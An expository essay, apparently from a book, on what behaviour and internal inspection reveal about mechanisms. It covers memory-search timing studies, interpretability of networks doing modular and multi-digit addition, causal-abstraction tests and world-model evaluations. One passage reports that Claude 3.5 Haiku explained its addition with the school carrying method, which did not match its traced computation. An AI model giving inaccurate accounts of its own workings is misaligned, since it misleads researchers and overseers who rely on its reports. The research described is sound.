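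Anderson gave a general method for building a system that uses descriptions but behaves like one that uses images. Let f translate each image into a description, with a different description for every image, and let T be any process that transforms images. The corresponding process for descriptions, T′, translates a description back into an image, applies T and translates the result into a description. For any image x, T′(f(x)) = f(T(x)). If we adjust the system's first and last stages in the same way, the translations cancel out and both systems give the same answers. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone cannot decide between images and propositions, although physiological evidence might. This problem differs from Moore's limit on finite experiments because it would remain even if we had a complete record of behaviour.

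The equation T′(f(x)) = f(T(x)) makes f an isomorphism, so Anderson's two systems have the same formal structure. His argument is a serious problem for inferring the format of a representation from behaviour, but not for inferring its formal structure.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth published replies in 1979. One objection was that the offsetting process may be implausibly complicated. A system that translated its descriptions into images and back at every step would contain the whole image system as well as the translator. Translating would also take time. If each translation took 10 milliseconds, turning a shape by one degree would take more than 20 milliseconds, but people do it in 17. The system could save time by translating only at the beginning and the end, but then it would be rotating images in between.

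This objection works against the general recipe but not against every rival. A rival that adds one degree at a time to a list of directions is simple and needs no translation. Its small steps seem arbitrary, because the list doesn't require them, but the image theory has the same weakness. A computer can redraw a stored picture at any angle without drawing the angles in between.

Pylyshyn, who opposed the image theory, wanted a stricter standard for theories of cognition. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, with the same representations and basic operations. Pylyshyn called the fixed set of basic operations and memory resources the functional architecture. Theorists who accept this standard can offset a change of representation with a new process only if they can build that process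 from operations the architecture provides. The same operations must also explain how people perform other tasks.

To find out what belongs to the architecture, Pylyshyn proposed testing whether an effect changes with people's beliefs and goals. If it does, it cannot come from a fixed basic operation. For example, people take longer to scan between two places on an imagined map when the places are further apart. But when Pylyshyn had people imagine the map and judge the compass bearing of one place from another, the distance made no difference. This suggests that the scanning effect came from what people were trying to imagine, not from the format of a mental map.

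Strong equivalence is a good goal for a theory of mechanism, but it is hard to establish from response times. To count the steps in a process, we need to know which operations are basic. Pylyshyn's test can rule out candidates, but an operation that passes might still consist of several smaller ones.

### Making one item harder

Experimenters can learn more about memory search if they keep the list length constant and vary the difficulty of each item separately. In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa worked out what can be inferred from whole distributions of response times in such an experiment. With two items there are four conditions: both easy, only the first hard, only the second hard, and both hard. Suppose an easy comparison always takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one always takes 80.

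| Mechanism | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both | 80 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| Parallel, finishes both | 40 | 80 | 80 | −40 |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 40 | 40 | 80 | +40 |

The contrast is the time when both items are hard plus the time when both are easy, minus the times for the two conditions with one hard item. It is zero for the serial search because each hard item adds 40 milliseconds, whether the other item is hard or easy. In the parallel search that finishes both items, a second hard item adds no time because the person is already waiting for the first.

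Real comparison times vary, which makes the contrast harder to detect. If a parallel search finishes both comparisons, and their times are independent and exponential with averages of 40 or 80 milliseconds, the contrast shrinks from −40 to about −7 milliseconds.

Townsend and Nozawa therefore calculated the same contrast at every moment, using the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded. With the fixed times in the table, the contrast for the serial search is −1 between 80 and 120 milliseconds, because only the trials with two easy items are over. It is +1 between 120 and 160 milliseconds, because only the trials with two hard items are still going. When comparison times vary, the contrast follows a curve that dips below zero and then rises above it, with equal areas below and above zero.

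For independent parallel comparisons that both have to finish, the curve never rises above zero. The probability that both have finished is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose that after 100 milliseconds an easy comparison has finished with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.6. The probability that the person has not yet responded is then 0.19 with two easy items, 0.46 with one easy and one hard item, and 0.64 with two hard items. The contrast is 0.64 + 0.19 − 0.46 − 0.46 = −0.09, which is −(0.9 − 0.6)². The same algebra works at every moment and for any distribution of comparison times, provided that an easy comparison is always at least as likely as a hard one to have finished.

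The curve can also distinguish mechanisms that the average cannot. One kind of parallel search pools the evidence from both items into a single total and responds when the total is high enough. Its average contrast is positive, like that of the search that stops at the first item to finish. But the pooling search's curve first dips below zero, while the curve for the search that stops at the first item is never negative.

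These tests assume selective influence, which means that making one item harder affects only the time for that item. The sharing model from the two-digit example violates this assumption. Suppose an easy item needs 40 milliseconds of work at full capacity and a hard one needs 80. As long as no capacity is idle, the response time equals the total work, however the person divides capacity between the items. It is 80 milliseconds for two easy items, 120 for one of each and 160 for two hard ones. If B is hard, making A hard as well delays the end of B's comparison from 120 to 160 milliseconds. The sharing model gives exactly the same results as the serial model, so a contrast of zero cannot rule it out.

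Another test that Townsend describes counts against both serial processing and parallel processing with a fixed capacity. People see five items either together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. If they process items serially, they have only about 40 milliseconds for each item when all five appear together, so they should be less accurate. They should also be less accurate if they divide a fixed capacity among the items, since a fifth of the capacity does as much work in 200 milliseconds as all of it does in 40. Two studies, from 1969 and 1972, favoured parallel processing, but they tested perception, and people may search their memory differently.

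Psychologists have also applied the design with easy and hard items to Sternberg's task. Five people in Belgrade memorised two nonsense words, such as MAL and NAM, and then decided whether a test word was one of them. A memorised word was hard to reject if it sounded like the test word and easy if it did not. The experimenters analysed the trials where the correct answer was "no", because people then have to check both words. Each person completed thousands of trials over many days.

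One person's curves had the serial shape whether the test word came 0.7 or 2 seconds after the list. Another's had the parallel shape at both delays, with average contrasts of −37 and −43 milliseconds. The other three seemed to search serially after the short delay and in parallel after the long one. If the experimenters had averaged everyone's results, they would have concluded that people search serially.

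Sternberg's first experiment used a two-second delay, at which four of these five people appeared to search in parallel. But results from five people searching two-word lists are not enough to overturn the original conclusion, and the experimenters called their findings about the delay and individual differences extremely tentative. The evidence for parallel search is stronger than that for serial search, because a clearly negative contrast rules out any serial search that meets the assumptions, while the serial pattern could also come from parallel search with sharing. Sternberg reviewed the competing explanations in 2016 and, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, still considered serial exhaustive search the best one.

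### Timing any physical system

In *Distributional signatures of computation* (October 2026), van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues proposed using distributions of computation times to study any physical system, including brains, AI systems and quantum computers. They argue that different mechanisms produce distributions with different shapes. For example, a search that checks locations in order should produce a flat distribution if the target is equally likely to be anywhere. A system that gradually accumulates evidence should produce many short times and a few very long ones.

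They tested the idea on visual search. People looked for a small face made of 7 × 7 black and white pixels, hidden in a random pattern of between 400 and nearly 320,000 pixels. To allow for drawing the image and moving the mouse, van Valkenhoef and colleagues subtracted the times people took when the face was bright pink. Of the 94 participants, one completed 1,398 trials to illustrate the shape of the distribution. The others averaged 171 each, and van Valkenhoef and colleagues compared their times with those of three models:

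- The random model samples locations at random. It keeps a map of how likely the target is to be at each location but does not use the map to decide where to look.
- The guided model keeps the same kind of map and always samples the most likely location.
- The third model is a small neural network that views a patch of 90 × 90 pixels at a time. If it detects a possible target, it looks at the same patch again, and otherwise it jumps to another at random. It does not remember where it has already looked.

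Average search times rose roughly in line with the number of pixels for all three models and for the participant with 1,398 trials, so the averages could not distinguish between the models. To compare the distributions, van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided every search time by the number of pixels and rescaled each model's time steps to fit each person's speed. They then measured the largest gap between each person's cumulative distribution and each model's, and calculated the probability of that person's times under the model. The neural network fit best on both measures, followed by the guided model and then the random one.

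The distributions contain more information. For example, suppose a picture has 100 patches. One searcher checks them in order, spending 0.2 seconds on each. Another picks patches at random, spending 0.1 seconds on each and forgetting which ones they have seen. Both take about 10 seconds on average, but the orderly searcher never takes more than 20 seconds, while the forgetful one takes longer than that in about 13 per cent of searches.

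It is less clear why the neural network fits people best. Its memory is different, but unlike the other models, it also works on the actual picture, processes many locations at once and takes extra time to verify a target. Any of these differences could affect the distribution. The comparison also shows only which of three models comes closest. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can have similar distributions and that a system may use several at once.

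The orderly searcher could even produce the forgetful searcher's distribution. Suppose the time the orderly searcher takes for a complete scan varies from search to search, following a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2 and an average of 20 seconds. The time to find the target then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 seconds, which is almost exactly the forgetful searcher's distribution. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to measure something else, such as where the searchers look.

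Van Valkenhoef and colleagues suggest applying their method to large AI systems but have not yet done so. Timing may reveal less about a language model than about a person, because a standard transformer does about the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question is.

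## Addition in neural networks: one task, several algorithms

Researchers can read every value inside a small neural network, whereas psychologists who time memory search never see the comparisons, so it should be much easier to discover how a network does a sum. Researchers usually study modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. Many of the networks studied used a modulus of 59, which allows 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions. Researchers train a network on some of these questions and test it on the rest, so memorizing the training answers is not enough.

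The network holds each number as an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 values that training adjusts. The embeddings start out random, and the network is not given the order of the numbers. But training tends to arrange the embeddings in circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The numbers don't have to be in order around the circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found a circle on which each number was 17 places further round than the previous number, so the neighbours of 0 were 7 and 52.

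### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add with such a circle. Both first space the numbers evenly round a circle of radius 1, so they are 30 degrees apart if the modulus is 12. The number 8 is then at 240 degrees, with coordinates (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees. The network works with coordinates instead of angles, so it needs two formulas from trigonometry:

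cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The first gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its direction matches that of this point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle, scores −1.

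These formulas multiply a value from one input by a value from the other. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. A network without working attention must compute these products another way.

The Pizza algorithm does not need this multiplication. It averages the two points, which for 8 and 6 gives (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle at 210 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and the average of their points is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. For any two numbers that add up to 2, the average of their points is on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

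To find the slice, the network can use absolute values, which are easy to build from its ordinary units. These units are usually ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so two ReLUs with inputs of opposite sign add up to an absolute value. For 8 + 6, the network takes the absolute values of the average's two coordinates and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at 63 degrees, close enough to 2's angle of 60 degrees that 2, the right answer, gets the highest score. It scores 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

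The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 8 and 2 average to the centre, and so do 9 and 3, although the answers are 10 and 0. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some pairs average to a point less than 3 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair that is almost opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly.

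That network also had a more ingenious remedy, a set of companion circles on which every number's angle is doubled. On a clock face, doubling puts both 8 and 2 at 120 degrees, so their average is there too. The opposite direction, 300 degrees, is where their sum, 10, sits on the original circle.

### Telling the two apart

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described the Clock algorithm in a transformer trained on modular addition. Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with standard attention, which can weight inputs differently, and one with constant attention, which weights all inputs equally. Both had circular embeddings, but the internal behaviour of the constant-attention network did not match the Clock formulas.

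One way to tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart is to change each input's embedding slightly and see how the scores change. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were, on a scale where 100 per cent means identical, and got 99.4 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33.4 per cent for the other. The Clock formula gives an average of about zero, so the second network was some way from an exact Clock.

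Another test uses the scores of the correct answers. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers (ignoring its sign). That factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0.5 for 11 + 3, so the Pizza network should give some correct answers lower scores than others, depending on how far apart the two numbers are. On each of the three main circles of the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

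The factor also matters for what we count as behaviour. We can tell the two networks apart from a record of every score, but not from their choices alone, because both always choose the right answer. Recording the scores is much like recording a person's response times as well as which lever they pulled.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many more transformers with attention set anywhere between constant and standard. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza, while those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable, whereas each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

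All the networks in this comparison answered held-out questions perfectly and had circular embeddings, but many other networks with perfect accuracy did not have circular embeddings. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer met the strict test for circularity, and no more than 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

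Even in a very small network, circles are only one possible outcome. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 17. At most 18 of 100 random starts produced a circle, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. Most of the others produced grids, often with gaps or misplaced numbers. The circular networks answered 60 to 77 per cent of unseen questions correctly, and the others 18 to 52 per cent.

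### Was there ever a Clock?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the two kinds of transformer learn different algorithms. It argues that both learn something close to the Pizza and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

They start from the neurons that receive the output of the attention layer. Most of these neurons respond to one wave that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If the numbers are at angles a and b, the input to such a neuron is cos(a + s) + cos(b + t), where s and t are shifts that training sets. If s and t are equal, this can be rewritten as

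(cos a + cos b) cos s − (sin a + sin b) sin s.

The neuron's output then depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. If s and t vary independently across neurons, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates, whose possible values form a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share one point.

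Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that the shifts were nearly equal under both constant and standard attention. They also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within the group of neurons they examined, and the points filled a disc. In a simpler network that had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus.

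This is strong evidence that the 2023 contrast was too sharp, but some difference remains. In transformers with standard attention, a few neurons also respond directly to a + b, as the Clock requires. The nudging test still separated the two architectures clearly on average, though individual networks overlapped. Standard attention may add a little of the Clock to a network that is mostly Pizza.

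### Remainders without factors

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) had already proposed a more abstract procedure that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem: if a modulus is the product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders after division by each factor determine the number.

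For example, because 12 is 3 × 4, we can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 by adding them modulo 3 and modulo 4. Both sums give 2. Modulo 3, the answer could be 2, 5, 8 or 11, and modulo 4, it could be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of the factor.

This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three main circles. Neighbouring numbers differed by 7 on the first, by 20 on the second and by 4 on the third. If the answer is 20, the nearest alternatives are 13 and 27 on the first circle, 0 and 40 on the second, and 16 and 24 on the third. Each circle narrows the answer to a different neighbourhood, and only 20 is at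 the centre of all three.

With one circle and ideal Clock scores, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.994, so a little noise could put a neighbour ahead. With all three circles, the right answer scores 3 and no other scores more than 1.94. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, four randomly chosen circles give at least an even chance that the right answer leads all others by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 5,900, eight circles are enough.

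In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the number of circles did grow roughly logarithmically. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 tended to use circles that correspond to exact factors, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. When the researchers replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves, many networks with one to four layers kept their accuracy. Simple waves were enough in ordinary networks, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on a + b.

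The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker than it seems. A wave is positive on one stretch of the circle and negative on the rest, so any neuron that follows a wave and cuts off negative values will respond to a set of neighbouring numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is simple because the definition is powerful. The more informative findings are that the neurons follow waves at all and that a handful of circles is enough.

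These findings illustrate how a claim can describe structure without determining the algorithm. A complete record of correct answers is enough to show that adding 1 moves the network's answers through a single cycle of 59. Every network that adds correctly has this structure, whether it uses angles, averages or a table of all 3,481 answers. The circles can't be inferred from the answers, and researchers found them only by looking inside the networks. The approximate remainder procedure is more specific than the structure but less specific than a particular algorithm, because it specifies several circles and a way of combining them but not how the network adds on each one. McCracken and colleagues call it an algorithm in their main text, but their appendix assigns it to Marr's computational level.

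### How language models add 36 and 59

Ordinary addition has no modulus, and the numbers can have any length. Muşat reports Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez's finding that small transformers trained on multi-digit addition handle each digit in a separate stream and use different methods for different positions. Large language models have mostly learned to add from ordinary text. Many read 36 and 59 as one unit of text each and have to produce 95 in one step, without writing down a carry. Researchers have given three accounts of how they do this.

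Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in early 2025 that language models use something like the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three represented a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, you add their angles, 216 and 324 degrees. The total is a full turn plus 180 degrees, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, which corresponds to 95, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are less than four degrees apart.

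In the second account, there is no single algorithm. In late 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and described a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and each raised the scores of the answers that fitted its pattern. The right answer scored highest because many neurons raised its score. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a question, accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of neurons at random.

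Both accounts may be right about the two models they have in common, even though they seem to contradict each other. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is a heuristic when considered on its own, but together with nine others for the remaining digits, it covers the circle that repeats every 10. The difference would show up in the models' errors. A model that rotates a helix should add numbers that were rare in its training data about as well as familiar ones, whereas a collection of heuristics could have gaps anywhere.

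Anthropic's researchers published the third account, of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. They then traced how the second network's features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) influenced one another on a single question, and tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

Researchers found that the model computed 36 + 59 along several parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. Another combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and determined that the answer ends in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the model could answer 95 without carrying. The features for combining 6 and 9 also became active in different kinds of text, for instance where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This reuse is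 better evidence of a general mechanism than a correct sum would be.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got the correct answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This didn't match the steps they had traced. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add because that helped it predict text. A researcher who relied on its explanation would have inferred the wrong algorithm. Tracing is limited too, and Anthropic's researchers said it gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

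These models date from 2021 to 2024. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable, and many write out long workings before they answer. A model that writes down a carry can read it again at the next step, so the school method may accurately describe what it does.

### When an algorithm describes a network

The helix and the heuristics both describe networks at a higher level than the weights, and other kinds of description are possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers in the 1990s sorted the internal states of recurrent networks into groups and modelled the networks as finite automata. Many researchers now use a test based on causal abstraction to decide whether such a description is correct.

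Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first adds two of them to get a subtotal. For 8 + 6 + 5 the subtotal is 14, and for 1 + 2 + 5 it is 3. If we replace the subtotal in the second sum with the one from the first, the algorithm should answer 19 instead of 8. We then make the same swap inside the network, as Grant and colleagues did with their counting networks, and see whether it also answers 19. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

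Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A mapping τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

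τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. This requirement resembles a homomorphism, but it applies to interventions as well as to ordinary inputs. It therefore rules out the stone that "counts" in the morning sun, because no intervention can make the stone skip a number.

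Researchers usually have to redescribe the network's activity before the test works. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and computes whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. No set of units held these intermediate results, but researchers found them after rotating the activity onto new axes. Deciding how much redescription to allow is difficult.

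### More than one algorithm passes

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of the task that Zhong and colleagues studied.

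There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the trained network, and each passed with perfect interchange accuracy in several places in the network. They also tried the reverse order, first looking for circuits, parts of the network that can compute XOR by themselves, and then interpreting them. They found many circuits, and more than one consistent interpretation of what the neurons in a single circuit were doing.

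XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A task with thousands of inputs and several intermediate steps would presumably rule out more explanations. But the example shows that a perfect score on the standard tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique, even when researchers have complete access to the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same answers, if there is no limit on how complicated the redescription can be. The proof requires some fairly weak conditions, for example that different inputs lead to different internal activity.

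They tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on a task that involves working out who received something. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". With a flexible enough mapping, the untrained models reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves this task. The mapping itself must have performed the computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

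Most researchers avoid this problem by restricting the mapping to rotations or other linear operations. But there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a mapping that is too weak and one powerful enough to find any algorithm. However, they found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the mapping needed may help show whether the network has learned the algorithm.

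Geiger and colleagues accept that a complicated mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets researchers control the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if we explain a child's ability to tell whether two pairs of shapes match in the same way by an algorithm for comparing pairs, we expect her to manage with arrows too. A mapping fitted to a fixed set of examples gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation. I think their view also has practical support, since Sutter and colleagues' guaranteed mappings were often very hard to find, whereas the useful ones can usually be found with a simple rotation.

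Geiger and colleagues compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with the one by Piantadosi and Gallistel. Both show that a system that succeeds at a task must contain a certain structure, and neither limits how complicated the mapping to that structure can be. The comparison is fair, but in the Myhill–Nerode argument behaviour determines the mapping, because each state maps to the class of histories with the same future. Researchers therefore can't adjust the mapping to suit a theory. They can fit rival algorithms to the same network because behaviour doesn't determine the steps between input and output in this way.

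### Strong signals and important ones

Researchers also have to decide which activity to examine, and they usually start with whatever varies most. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead them. It reviews experiments on a network that learned to compute two independent properties of a string of 0s and 1s. The easy one was whether a particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The network computed both reliably, and its final layer used the two results in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the preceding layer's activity, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

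A plot of the main dimensions of this activity would show two clear clusters for the easy question and almost no sign of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a structure matters because it is easy to see. The companion circles in the Pizza network were plain to see in its embeddings, but the network answered only 16.7 per cent of questions correctly with those circles alone, compared with 99.7 per cent with the three main circles alone. For the same reason, the finding that two dimensions account for 99 per cent of the variation in a supposed Clock network does not prove that the remaining 1 per cent is unimportant. A better test is to replace the neurons with fitted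 waves and check the answers, as McCracken and colleagues did.

Interventions do not completely solve this problem, because researchers generally choose what to change by looking for strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can overwhelm another that normally contributes, so that the first appears to produce the behaviour alone. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking whether the known mechanisms account for all of it.

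In the extreme case, a system can compute with values that look meaningless. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version can add hours on a clock. It encodes each number n from 0 to 11 as the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 13, so the codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on are 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10 and 7. To add 8 and 6, it multiplies their codes, 9 and 12, to get 108. Dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the code for 2.

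The codes under multiplication are isomorphic to the hours under addition, so this system has the structure that its behaviour implies, but nobody would recognise a clock face in its internal values. If the prime were much larger than 13, decoding these values could be extremely slow. Serious encrypted computation is also slow. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

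## Street maps and goals: world models inferred from what a model does

A street map is a formal structure whose states are intersections and whose operations are turns. Someone who knows the map can get round a closed road or recover from a wrong turn, which someone who has only memorised routes may be unable to do. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal structure that tracks the states of an environment and how they change. Some have tried to find out from a network's outputs alone whether it has learned one.

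### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. They computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions, such as north, north, east. The networks never received a map or any information about where a turn led.

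They trained separate networks on three kinds of route. The first was always the shortest path. The second was the path that would be shortest if traffic had altered the length of every street at random. The third was a random walk.

The networks seemed to have learned the city's street map. Given new pairs of start and destination, they produced legal routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. The turn that each network rated most likely was almost always legal. Probes could also identify the current intersection from a network's internal activity in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

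### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to show why a high rate of legal next steps proves little. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and a move is legal if its column is not full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of board positions.

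This program treats all boards as the same, but looking only at the next move rarely reveals this. Suppose two boards are identical except that column 4 has room for two more discs on one and three on the other. The same moves are legal on both until two more discs go into column 4. A third is then legal on only one board, so an experimenter has to look three moves ahead to find the difference.

Perfect accuracy would be much stronger evidence. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of every length. But a model that is nearly perfect at single steps may still have a structure very different from the correct one.

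The taxi routes come from a finite automaton. Each of its states combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million of them. Vafa and colleagues turned the two halves of the Myhill–Nerode theorem into tests:

- In the compression test, two routes lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. They then checked that it gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other route too.
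- In the distinction test, two routes lead to different states, so some continuations should be possible after only one of them. Recall is the proportion of these real differences that the network respects. Precision is the proportion of the network's own differences that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
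| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The compression test is strict, because a single mismatch counts as failure. If every turn had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mismatch and each continuation had 40 turns, a network would fail about 70 per cent of the time. The distinction test also penalised the networks trained on shortest paths. The real map allows turns that lead away from the destination, but their training routes avoided such turns. These networks lost recall by rejecting them, even though doing so was consistent with their training.

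The network trained on random walks did not have that disadvantage, and it still failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead.

### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route included a turn that did not exist. The map for the random-walk network had streets that crossed over others like flyovers, and streets labelled north-west that ran east.

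When the researchers added the same proportion of random errors to correct routes, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes by a network with the right map would not explain the false streets. However, the algorithm draws a map whether or not the network contains anything like one. The false streets are therefore better evidence that the network's errors do not fit the real map than that the network has a strange map of its own.

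The errors matter when a network has to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the proportion of legal routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 per cent to about two thirds. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell below one in ten. The random-walk network, which had done better on the distinction test, also handled detours much better. More than 90 per cent of its routes were legal even when half of its turns were detours.

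The tests also work on a language model that researchers can reach only by typing questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people. But when given two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases.

### Kepler's planets and Newton's

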